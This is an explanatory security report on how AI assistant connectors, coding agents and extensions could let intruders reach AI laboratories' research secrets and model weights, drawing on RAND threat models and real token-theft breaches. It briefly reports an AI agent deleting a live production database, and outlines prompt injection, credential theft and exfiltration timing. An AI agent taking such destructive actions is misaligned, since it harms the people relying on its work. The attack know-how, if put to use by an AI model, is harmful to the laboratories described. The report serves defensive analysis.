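# Third-party AI integrations as a route to model-weight theft and laboratory compromise

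## What connected AI assistants can reach, and what a laboratory has to lose

A third-party AI integration is a standing link that lets an AI service read, and often act in, another organisation's systems. Companies set up these links, also called connectors, so that an assistant can search mail, write up meetings, draft documents or change code. Like staff at other companies, those at the laboratories that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend the day in mail, documents, chat, tickets and code repositories, together called the workspace. Unlike most companies, these laboratories also own model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

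Weights are mostly kept outside the workspace, in the restricted systems that store, train and run models (the weight environment). An intruder who takes over an assistant's connection starts in the workspace and would normally have to get from there into the weight environment. However, Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that researchers' own machines and laptops sometimes still held weights, and expected laboratories to scale the practice back.

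### How an assistant gets its access

Suppose an employee wants an assistant that joins video calls, takes notes and files them beside the right documents. The employee signs up with a work account. The account's provider, say Google, shows a window listing the permissions the assistant needs: to see the calendar, read and edit documents, and perhaps read mail. The employee grants them by pressing "Allow".

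That button starts a protocol called OAuth, whose steps Google sets out for developers. The assistant's vendor has already registered its application with Google. When the employee signs up, the vendor's site sends the browser to Google, which checks who the employee is and asks for consent. Google then issues the vendor a code, which the vendor exchanges for an access token and a refresh token. The vendor's servers present the access token whenever they fetch a file or a calendar entry. It covers only the permissions, called scopes, that the employee approved, so a token for the calendar does not open the contacts list. The access token usually expires after an hour, and the vendor then uses the refresh token to get a new one. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* explains that the employee need not be present for this if the vendor asked for offline access at the start.

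The vendor never learns the password, which is an improvement on the old habit of typing one's password into somebody else's website, but a thief can steal the token instead. The common kind is a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012) define in its standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, as one that any party in possession of it can use in the same way as any other. A thief who copies it from the vendor's servers needs neither the password, which the employee has already supplied, nor the phone code that many companies require as a second login step. Microsoft explains in its guidance for investigators that a stolen token works even where its owner has passed multifactor authentication, because the service treats the check as done.

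Companies use the same mechanism for their own logins. With single sign-on, an identity service checks an employee once and issues a signed token that many other services accept. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a trade-off in this design. Many services check the token's signature and validity period without going back to the identity service each time, which suits large systems but makes a token hard to withdraw early. If an intruder gets the key that signs the tokens, the damage can spread from service to service, which security specialists call lateral movement. The draft describes a case in which foreign intruders used one stolen key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from a single US agency.

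How long the meeting assistant keeps its access depends on the provider's rules. Closing the laptop does not affect a refresh token on the vendor's servers. According to *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?*, a support page from Nylas, whose software connects applications to mail accounts, a Google refresh token expires after six months without use. An assistant that checks the calendar every morning will never reach that limit. The token also ends if the user withdraws the application's access. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* states that changing the password cancels tokens that carry mail scopes, with a few exceptions, but a token for the calendar alone survives.

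Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* says that, in Microsoft's own services, neither resetting a password nor newly requiring multifactor authentication works against a malicious application that a user has approved, because the application is outside the organisation. The guidance covers applications that were malicious from the start, but a customer is in much the same position when an honest vendor loses its tokens, and may not know that there is anything to revoke.

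Something close to the example happened in 2026. Context AI, which makes an AI office suite, reported in its *Security Update* (2026) that an intruder in its cloud systems had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens and appeared to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel had never bought the product, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. This is the vendor's version, and it holds Vercel's settings partly responsible, but the sequence of events is what one would expect from the protocol.

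### Assistants, coding agents and browser extensions

The meeting assistant is a productivity assistant, a tool for mail, documents, calendars and chat. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, one such product, connects to Google Drive, SharePoint, Outlook, GitHub and other services. A link that an individual sets up gives access to whatever that person is allowed to see. A new recruit's link might reach very little, but a research manager's link, or any employee's at a company that leaves most documents open to all staff, might reach most of what the organisation has written down.

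Some of ChatGPT's links fetch material only when a user asks for it. Others, which OpenAI calls sync apps, copy the content into an encrypted index on OpenAI's side and update it every hour. An administrator can also set up a sync app for a whole company. It then runs on privileged credentials that cover everyone's files, and software applies each person's existing permissions. OpenAI may therefore hold a copy of the documents as well as the means to fetch more. It encrypts the stored access tokens and keeps them out of the text that the model processes. This makes the tokens harder to extract by prompt injection, in which text planted in a document gets the assistant to follow an outsider's instructions, but it does not by itself stop an assistant from misusing its legitimate access.

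Productivity assistants can increasingly make changes too. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and SharePoint among the tools that ChatGPT can write to. Depending on the application, administrators can choose approval settings from "Always ask" to "Never ask", and some especially risky actions may be blocked outright.

A coding agent reads a code repository, edits files and runs programs, often on the developer's own computer and with the developer's permissions. Its credentials, and those of the other programs it calls, are commonly stored on that computer too, in configuration files, environment settings or the operating system's password store. An agent with broad permissions may therefore be able to use credentials that nobody deliberately gave it, such as a key to a cloud account left over from an earlier project. Add-ons can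 extend its access further. A plugin for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can include connections to outside servers and scripts that run automatically at set points. OpenAI advises customers to review which commands these start, which credentials they require and where on the network they connect. Administrators can confine the agent with a sandbox and with rules about when it must ask for approval. Without such limits, an agent can do damage even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025, according to the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, an AI agent from the start-up Replit deleted a live production database.

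Coding agents probably pose a greater risk to a laboratory than note-takers do. Researchers write the code that launches training runs, and the keys needed to start those runs must be stored somewhere. Whether an agent can reach those keys depends on how the laboratory has separated its systems, which outsiders rarely know.

Browser extensions are small programs that a user adds to a web browser, for instance to summarise a page or rewrite an email. Many request permission to read and change the pages the user visits. An extension with that permission can read a confidential document in an open tab without an OAuth token, because the employee has already logged in. It can also alter what appears on the page or submit a form in the employee's name. Some extensions do hold tokens, and Google includes Chrome extensions among the installed applications that can request them. These tokens may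 stay in the browser's storage on the employee's computer, or the extension's maker may keep a refresh token on its own server. Infostealers are malware that searches the browser's storage and copies saved passwords, login cookies and tokens.

These tools overlap. One product can come as a web service, a browser extension and a plugin for a coding agent, and each form adds to the places where its credentials are stored.

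### What an intruder could take

A headline about a "breach" at an AI company can refer to any of four losses, with very different consequences.

The one that specialists discuss most often is the theft of weights. The thief can run the model on other hardware, adapt it, and remove the safety training that its developer applied, as Thiergart points out. The developer has no way to switch the copy off. Weights are also large. Their size is roughly the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and in the usual 16-bit format each takes two bytes:

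405 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 gigabytes.

A 5,000-word research memo saved as plain text takes up about 30,000 bytes, at roughly six bytes a word. The weights are 27 million times larger. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the weights would take about 1.8 hours to transfer and the memo a fraction of a millisecond. Storing the weights at one byte per parameter would halve their transfer time but barely change the comparison. Leading laboratories generally do not publish the size of their best models, so the example gives only an order of magnitude. The size of the weights does not prevent theft, but it makes their transfer easier to notice and limit than that of a memo, which looks like any other attachment.

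Research secrets, meaning the techniques, code, results and plans that help build better models, may be very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the core of this category, which it calls "algorithmic insights". These include methods for designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. According to the report, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain a year. An outsider who obtained such techniques early could avoid a good part of the work behind these gains.

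The RAND report contrasts stolen weights with stolen techniques. Weights are a finished product that a thief can use at once. Using a stolen technique takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, but the technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the core of this method before publication could have made each of their later models much more useful. Other secrets lose their value within weeks, because a competitor finds the same thing or the field moves on. The two categories overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

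For connected assistants, the important difference between research secrets and model weights is where they are kept. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues locate these secrets in code, documentation, internal messages and people's heads. The first three are close to what productivity assistants and coding agents ordinarily read. An intruder with a stolen token may therefore reach research secrets without any lateral movement, whereas reaching weights would usually take several further steps.

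Credentials are the third thing a laboratory can lose. These are passwords, tokens and the keys that programs use to identify themselves, and their value depends on what they give access to. A laboratory can cancel stolen credentials if it knows which ones are gone and acts before somebody uses them, but it has no similar remedy for a copied memo.

Finally, an outsider may use a model without permission and without taking its weights. A stolen customer account or API key is enough to query the model, and a stolen employee account might give access to an unreleased one. This can do serious harm, but it is a mistake to report it as model theft, because the model still runs on the laboratory's computers, where the laboratory can log requests, apply its filters and cut the outsider off.

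### Third parties and the evidence about them

"Third party" also covers three different arrangements. The meeting assistant is an outside vendor's tool that enters the laboratory's workspace, so the laboratory's security comes to depend partly on the vendor's. A laboratory can also connect its own assistant to outside services, as when an OpenAI employee connects Codex to a tool that another firm hosts. OpenAI warns customers who connect ChatGPT to a custom server through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking assistants to tools, to treat whatever they send there as shared externally. The same advice applies to OpenAI's own staff. Finally, some suppliers hold laboratory data because of the service they provide, such as firms that analyse web traffic or prepare training data. An intruder can steal data from one of these suppliers without touching an AI assistant or an OAuth token.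 The public cases involve different arrangements, and a theft from a supplier's database is little evidence of how far a stolen assistant token would get someone inside a laboratory.

The evidence on that question comes from several kinds of sources, none of which measures it directly. Expert threat models describe what attackers of different strength could plausibly do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, drew on 20 specialists, a literature scan and follow-up interviews, so their findings are informed judgement. Breach reports describe real events, but often come from the affected company, which wants to reassure customers and may expect a lawsuit. Security tests can show that an attack works against a particular product in a particular configuration, but that configuration may have changed by the time the results appear. Industry surveys cover many more organisations, but firms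 that sell security products run a good share of them, and few surveys single out AI laboratories. Laboratories' published commitments and the law show what companies have undertaken or must do, but not how well they do it. Companies also have little reason to announce an intrusion that nobody outside has noticed, so a short list of known incidents is weak evidence that there have been few.

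## What expert threat models say about the path from office tools to model weights

The two fullest public accounts of how someone might steal from an AI laboratory both come from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers only the weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended its framework to research secrets. Neither team set out to examine connected assistants, so readers have to piece together the path from an assistant to the weights from separate entries in long lists. The value of those entries depends on how the experts arrived at them.

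### How the experts judged what is feasible

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 study, or 31 by the count in its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others included government information security specialists, industry security experts and two people who work on insider threats. The team used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a separate way of getting closer to the weights, and they range from outdated software and stolen passwords to bribery and soldiers taking over a data centre. The team included a vector if it found a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them knew of cases that had never become public.

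The team sorted attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes, based on the resources behind a single operation. It then described five security levels (SL), each a set of defences that should stop attackers in the OC class with the same number.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
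| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The figures for people, time and money are rough upper bounds. Insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, have far fewer resources than the rest of OC3 but already have access. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND offered the levels as a rough blueprint for laboratories' voluntary safety policies, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach.

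Experts then scored each vector for each class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A score is the rough likelihood that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic SL1 defences. An attack succeeds if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even when harder steps remain. A high score for stolen credentials therefore means that credentials are easy to steal and useful, but the chance of losing the weights may still be low. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The team revised the scores over several rounds, including workshops, and described the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

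The scores also leave out how often attackers try. RAND points out that more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If 20 groups tried independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But neither study estimates the number of attempts, and the public record is a poor guide to it. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never been made public. Expert judgement of this kind can identify weak points and roughly who could exploit them, but not the yearly risk to a laboratory.

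Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the nine categories and the attacker classes. Ten of their 20 experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, the other ten contributed separately, and the team held eight longer interviews. The new list includes a vector only if it brings an attacker closer to a research secret, is feasible, requires its own defences and is distinct enough for professionals to tell it from the others. The vector also had to be absent from the 2024 list or need changes to fit research secrets.

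The team listed 44 vectors, counting 38 as inherited from the 2024 list and six as new. The new ones include hidden microphones, reading over somebody's shoulder and drawing secrets out of employees in friendly conversation. The two lists match less closely than those numbers suggest. The team counts an entry on leaks through coding assistants as inherited, but the 2024 list has no entry by that name.

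The scoring method also changed slightly. Participants gave yes-or-no judgements, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale, so a 5 probably reflects agreement among experts more than a high likelihood of success. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers another subject, and only the general findings are public. The panel also had little expertise in one relevant area, with one specialist in supply-chain attacks compared with three in human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people). The workshop took place 14 months before publication, which is a long time for judgements about AI tools.

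### What the studies say about credentials and suppliers

Stolen credentials are a separate category in both studies. In the 2024 study, this category covers tricking staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed credentials, and using initial access to collect more. As an example of exposure, RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved to GitHub, the code-hosting service, contained an unprotected secret such as a password or key. That figure covers GitHub users in general, and a leading laboratory may expose fewer.

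The 2026 panel judged several attack vectors feasible even for OC1, the amateur with $1,000, including exposed credentials, social engineering (tricking staff), faulty settings and tampering with outside software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these attacks need little skill because they succeed mainly when defenders make mistakes. They worry especially about outside software because most AI development relies on open-source packages, which strangers can contribute to or imitate. Tampering with hardware is much harder for the two weakest classes of attacker.

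Both studies also treat suppliers as a way into a laboratory. The 2024 list of risky services includes chat, video-conferencing and workspace software, and a separate entry covers vendors that hold a company's information. The later study names Slack, GitHub and Notion among the companies whose products process research secrets. It also warns about a laboratory's own AI tools. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may have wider permissions than any one employee, and so may show people code from repositories they aren't allowed to open.

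The evidence on credentials is firmer than the evidence on suppliers, because opinions in the 2024 interviews varied little on purely digital attacks, including credential theft, but varied a great deal on supply-chain attacks. Neither list has a separate entry for the tokens that an assistant's vendor holds, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention access tokens among the credentials that developers leave exposed. In 2024 RAND left out prompt injection unless it makes a system run code, because it considered other forms less likely to play a part in weight theft. The 2026 participants consistently put human intelligence gathering first, and worried more about an employee who talks too freely at a conference than about Slack.

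Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels (ISL) for research secrets, parallel to the levels for weights. A laboratory would first protect its models to a suitable level and then add the ISL measures. A few of these apply directly to connected tools. At ISL2, engineers with access to secrets may install only approved browser extensions. At ISL3, the laboratory divides its research into formal compartments and monitors what passes between them. Developers who handle sensitive work do not have to stop using coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor until ISL4. At ISL5, the most valuable research stays on networks with no outside connection.

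A laboratory can aim for different levels on the two scales. The team gives the example of a laboratory that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research secrets, because it considers the weights the more likely target. A stolen assistant connection would endanger such a laboratory's secrets much more than its models.

### From an assistant to research secrets

Neither study presents the route from an assistant to the weights as a single argument. Written out, it has five premises:

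1. Assistants hold access to the laboratory's workspace.
2. Outsiders can obtain that access.
3. The workspace contains research secrets, or credentials that are useful elsewhere.
4. Some of those credentials lead into the weight environment.
5. The weights can leave without anyone noticing.

The first three are enough to steal research secrets, because reading a document through a stolen connection amounts to copying it. Stealing the weights requires all five, and the thief must also find credentials in the workspace.

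A laboratory can avoid relying on an outside vendor by building its own assistant and running it on its own computers. That assistant still needs access to chat, documents and code to be useful, and anyone who takes over an employee's session also takes over the assistant. The RAND benchmarks do not require most laboratories to avoid outside assistants. A laboratory at ISL3 could let an outside coding assistant read its repositories, provided it had checked that the vendor's security was as good as its own. Staff may also connect unapproved tools, as at least one Vercel employee did with Context AI. It is therefore safe to assume that assistants have workspace access at companies in general, but whether they do at a particular laboratory depends on rules that outsiders seldom see.

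The premise that outsiders can obtain the access has good support, though it is more open to objection. The feasibility scores assume an average technology company with basic defences, and a leading laboratory should be better protected. SL2, for example, requires hardware security keys, small devices that resist phishing, for anyone who handles the weights or the code around them. But a hardware key doesn't protect against a token stolen from a vendor's servers, because the token works without a new login. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, in which intruders got in through one of Okta's own vendors. There is also a case from a leading laboratory, a July 2026 test that reached OpenAI's code through an employee's coding assistant.

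What an intruder would find in the workspace depends on how freely researchers share information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional laboratory whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the recipe depends on the training data. If there are no restrictions on sharing, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and anyone who breaks into one of their accounts can then get it.

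At ISL1, which the team labels current best practice, the same laboratory has single sign-on, multifactor authentication and encrypted chat. But Dr Chen can still open the training team's repository and read the full recipe, as can any other employee or anyone with a stolen employee login. At ISL2, the training team sends her only a summary, so an intruder in her account gets the summary and her own team's files. At ISL3, someone from the training team removes the techniques from the summary before it leaves the compartment, and a monitoring system flags the transfer as unusual.

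Compartments are the best answer to the claim that the workspace is full of secrets, because if each account opens only what its owner needs, most stolen accounts will reveal little. But Dr Chen only works alongside the team that owns the recipe. An intruder in a team member's account would still find the recipe at ISL2, and probably at ISL3 too, because only ISL4 requires two people to open the most sensitive material. An assistant that an administrator has connected for the whole company could be worse, since its credentials may cover every team.

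The story of Dr Chen shows how an attack could work. It is not evidence that any real laboratory has these weaknesses, but nothing in it requires unusual carelessness. All three premises are likely to hold for a laboratory below ISL3 that has connected outside assistants to its research, and an intruder could steal valuable research without accessing the weights.

### Do workspace credentials open the weight environment?

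The argument that access to office tools does not lead to model weights assumes that the laboratory keeps its weights in a well-separated environment. At SL2, the laboratory keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them and stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system. Staff can reach the weights only from the internal network or through a secure remote connection, and must confirm their identity with a hardware key. A token that opens someone's documents does not provide that network access, the hardware key or the encryption keys.

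SL3 is much stricter. Even authorised researchers can no longer read the file that contains the weights. They normally work through a narrow interface, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. Anyone who needs more freedom has to work in an environment that restricts what can leave it. No outside service has access to the weights, and changes to sensitive code need approval from at least two people. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Under these rules, an intruder who had stolen a researcher's entire digital identity could use the model but would still have trouble copying it. If a laboratory works this way, an attack that starts with the office assistant stops before it reaches the weights.

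The separation between office tools and model weights may be weaker than it appears, because the two environments can share user accounts. RAND recommends single sign-on from SL1 upwards, because fewer ways of logging in leave fewer to attack. But it can also mean that the weight environment accepts the same account a researcher uses for email. The separation then depends heavily on the extra checks between the two environments. Experts also told the RAND team about "break glass" access, which lets certain people reach sensitive systems in an emergency or for legal reasons. Some of these people can obtain all the relevant encryption keys, and some work in departments with little technical knowledge. An intruder who obtains such a person's credentials may avoid several defences at once.

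The environments also share code, which may matter more for coding agents. The programs that train and run models begin as files in a repository, which researchers and their agents edit every day. If an intruder can alter those files, the laboratory's own systems may carry the change into the weight environment without the intruder logging in there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the automated systems that build and test software as sensitive targets, because they contain research code and may have broad access to the rest of the organisation. The rule that two people must approve a change is meant to prevent tampering with code. In the 2024 study, RAND warns that the rule is worthless if an override or another route to the files lets somebody avoid it.

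Daily research also makes separation harder. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give researchers full access to the weights and so fall short of SL3. Training leaves behind checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model), and researchers make temporary copies that they forget to delete. A thief can use a weakly protected copy on a research server just as well as the official one. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

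The breach of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, shows how credentials can connect systems that look separate. According to RAND, intruders exploited an old flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, recorded what the employee typed and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material, which LastPass had every reason to guard well. The case makes it hard to assume that an intruder who starts outside a security boundary will stay there, though it proves nothing about how any AI laboratory's systems are set up.

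Both cases are sound, and which applies depends largely on whether a laboratory has reached SL3. RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the threat model for SL2, and an outsider who controls an employee's accounts looks much like an insider to the systems that check those accounts. SL2 does hinder such an intruder, but SL3 is the first level designed to withstand one. The RAND study notes that SL3's measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

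A laboratory with SL3 fully in place should therefore be able to stop a criminal group from moving from the workspace into the weight environment. It has no such assurance against a leading state, and the experts disagreed about that case. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

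### Can the weights leave in time?

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which favours the defender. Laboratories at SL2 log every sensitive interaction. SL3 laboratories add automatic alarms for unusual traffic, and at SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave, though experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work.

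The thief may not need the whole file, however. RAND notes that a model still performs decently when each parameter takes up only four bits, or half a byte. For Llama 3.1 405B, the published model whose size came up earlier, that gives:

405 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 202.5 billion bytes, or 202.5 gigabytes.

This smaller copy would take 27 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, compared with 1.8 hours for the 16-bit version. Some models contain specialised sections, only a few of which process any given word. The 2024 study warns that a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from perhaps a quarter of such a model's weights. It advises laboratories to set limits on outgoing data by assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

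The fifth premise is also stronger than a theft requires, because a thief who is noticed can still succeed by finishing before anyone intervenes. Logs that staff review once a day would help an investigation but would not prevent the theft. In the example above, an alarm would prevent it only if the alarm led a person or an automatic control to cut the connection within 27 minutes.

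## Breaches at other companies through stolen logins and connected software

RAND's experts were judging what attackers could plausibly do, but since 2022 several companies outside the AI laboratories have published accounts of real intrusions through stolen logins or connected tools, including how far the intruders got and how long they went unnoticed. Two of these breaches, at Salesloft in 2025 and at Context AI and Vercel in 2026, involved tokens that an AI vendor held for its users. Three earlier ones, at Heroku, at CircleCI and among Snowflake's customers, had no particular connection with AI, but the intruders used similar credentials.

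### How infostealers supply stolen logins

An infostealer usually arrives inside software that a person chose to download, such as a pirated program or a cheat for a computer game. It copies logins and sends them to whoever runs the malware, often with the browsing history, which shows what the passwords are for. It also steals login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in to a website. Like a stolen token, a valid cookie often lets the thief in without the password or the second login step.

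Criminals call the data from one infected computer a log, and they trade logs in bulk. A buyer does not have to know who spread the malware, and may have no target in mind until a company's name turns up. For example, iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reports that Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches, thought one group had probably compiled its list of logins from several collections of logs, some on the open internet and some on the dark web. Security firms gather the same logs and sell warnings to the companies whose logins appear in them.

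That group used its list in 2024 against customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses large datasets for other businesses. TechTarget dates the first known activity to 14 April and quotes Mandiant's finding that credentials for at least 79.7 per cent of the accounts the group used had been exposed before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that every case Mandiant handled began with a customer's stolen login, and that infostealers were the main source of these logins. CyberScoop reported that Snowflake's own systems had not been breached, that the accounts lacked multifactor authentication and that some of the credentials were several years old.

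The usual figure for the Snowflake thefts is 165 organisations. Pernet (2024), in *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*, describes these as organisations that lost data, but Infosecurity Magazine more carefully says they were notified of potential exposure. In either case, the thefts are weak evidence about AI laboratories, because a second login step would have stopped a thief who had only a password, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat that step as current best practice at laboratories.

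CircleCI automatically builds and tests other companies' software, so it holds many of their keys. CircleCI (2023) reported that malware reached an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 and that the company's antivirus software missed it. The malware stole the cookie from a session in which the engineer had already passed two-factor authentication, so the intruder could pose as the engineer from another computer.

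The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production, the live systems that serve customers. The intruder used that ability to explore the systems on 19 December and copy data on 22 December. The data included customers' tokens, keys and environment variables, settings that a program reads when it runs and that often contain passwords. CircleCI had encrypted all of this data, but the intruder also took the encryption keys from a running program. Model weights have a similar weakness, because a computer generally has to decrypt them before it can run the model.

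A customer noticed suspicious activity and told CircleCI on 29 December, 13 days after the infection. CircleCI worked out the extent of the breach by 4 January and warned all its customers that day. It could not check whether the thief had used the stolen keys to get into other companies' systems. Fewer than five customers had reported such access when CircleCI published its account.

### From a connected tool to a cloud account: Heroku and Travis CI

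A thief can take tokens in bulk from a company that holds them for its customers, rather than infecting one employee at a time. Heroku, an application host owned by Salesforce, kept a database of OAuth tokens for customers who had connected it to their GitHub accounts so that it could fetch their code. According to Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* (2022), an intruder downloaded the tokens on 7 April 2022.

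According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), the intruder then listed the organisations that most users of the affected applications belonged to, picked targets from the list and copied some of their private code. Dozens of organisations had code copied. A thief who steals a vendor's store of tokens can therefore discover afterwards that an AI laboratory is among the vendor's customers.

One of the targets was npm, a registry of JavaScript packages that GitHub owns. According to GitHub's *npm security update* (2022), the intruder used a stolen token to get into npm's private repositories, some of which contained access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. The intruder used one of those keys to get into npm's cloud storage and took private packages belonging to two organisations, along with a database backup containing usernames, email addresses and scrambled passwords from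 2015 for about 100,000 people. The intruder could also reach the storage that held published packages, but GitHub checked them and was confident that none had changed.

This is a real example of a credential left in the workspace opening a more sensitive environment, a step that the path to model weights depends on. The boundary between npm and GitHub's main site held. The two ran on separate infrastructure, and GitHub found no sign that the attack had affected the main site.

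GitHub detected the intrusion on 12 April, when somebody used the stolen AWS key, five days after the tokens were taken from Heroku. Its first assessment, published on 15 April, was that the intruder had not reached any user account data. GitHub first disclosed the access to the 100,000 old records in its update of 26 May.

Heroku traced its own breach to a token for a machine account, which is used by software rather than a person. The token was in an archived code repository that the intruder had apparently read through another third-party integration, which Heroku could not identify. GitHub had high confidence that the intruder had also stolen and used tokens issued to Travis CI, which builds and tests code as CircleCI does. Travis CI, however, traced the problem to the breach at Heroku and saw no risk to its customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Accessed Dozens of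 Repositories After OAuth Token Theft* (2022).

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft makes software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, a separate company's service where they kept sales records and support tickets. Drift's systems held the OAuth tokens for these connections, just as Heroku's systems had held tokens for connections to GitHub.

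The intruder had access to Salesloft's systems for months before using the stolen customer tokens. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025, according to a summary of Mandiant's investigation on Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Until June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, copied code from it and added a guest user, while also exploring the Salesloft and Drift systems. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and the final summary does not explain this either.

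*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, concluded that the main aim was to steal credentials. A Google Cloud spokesperson told AJC (2025), an Atlanta newspaper, that the data did contain victims' secrets.

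People who ask for technical help often paste in whatever might be relevant, so a sales database that stores support tickets can contain cloud keys. Cloudflare (2025), which runs security and delivery services for websites, found 104 of its customers' access tokens in the support tickets the intruder copied. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them. The intruder did not reach Cloudflare's services or infrastructure.

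Cloudflare also published an unusually detailed timeline. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruder tested a token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer. The token didn't work, and Cloudflare could not tell where it had come from, though it may have come from another Drift customer's data. From 12 to 14 August the intruder studied how Cloudflare's support system was organised, how much it contained and how many requests it would accept. After nearly two days without activity, the intruder returned on 16 August to count the tickets. On 17 August the intruder copied their text in just over three minutes, then tried to delete the record of the export, which Cloudflare reconstructed from other logs.

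Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August, six days after the attacker copied the data. By then, an alarm could only have helped with the clean-up. A laboratory's research notes are also text, and a thief who had spent a few days learning where they were could probably copy them just as fast.

#### How the assessment widened

Salesloft cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August and told customers who did not use the Salesforce connection that the problem did not affect them. Google's first report, on 26 August, repeated this. Two days later Google withdrew the reassurance and told every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. It had found that on 9 August the intruder had also used tokens from the Drift Email feature to read mail in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. CyberScoop's *Salesloft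 Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* noted that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools and quoted a Mandiant executive who had seen evidence of other affected platforms.

The mailbox access is the part of the breach most similar to the access an office assistant has. According to Larsen and colleagues, the intruder could read only those accounts at a company that somebody had specifically connected to Drift. The software company Elastic (2025) found that the breach had exposed one of its email accounts but not its Salesforce data. Connecting accounts individually thus limited the damage, although one mailbox can still hold a great deal, depending on whose it is. This evidence is of little use for judging the risk from an assistant that an administrator has connected to everyone's files.

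The number of organisations affected by the breach is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". A later Hacker News article (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. Google's figure is best read as a rough count of organisations that had reason to check. Google kept the same figure when it widened its warning, so it was not a new count covering all 58 types of connection.

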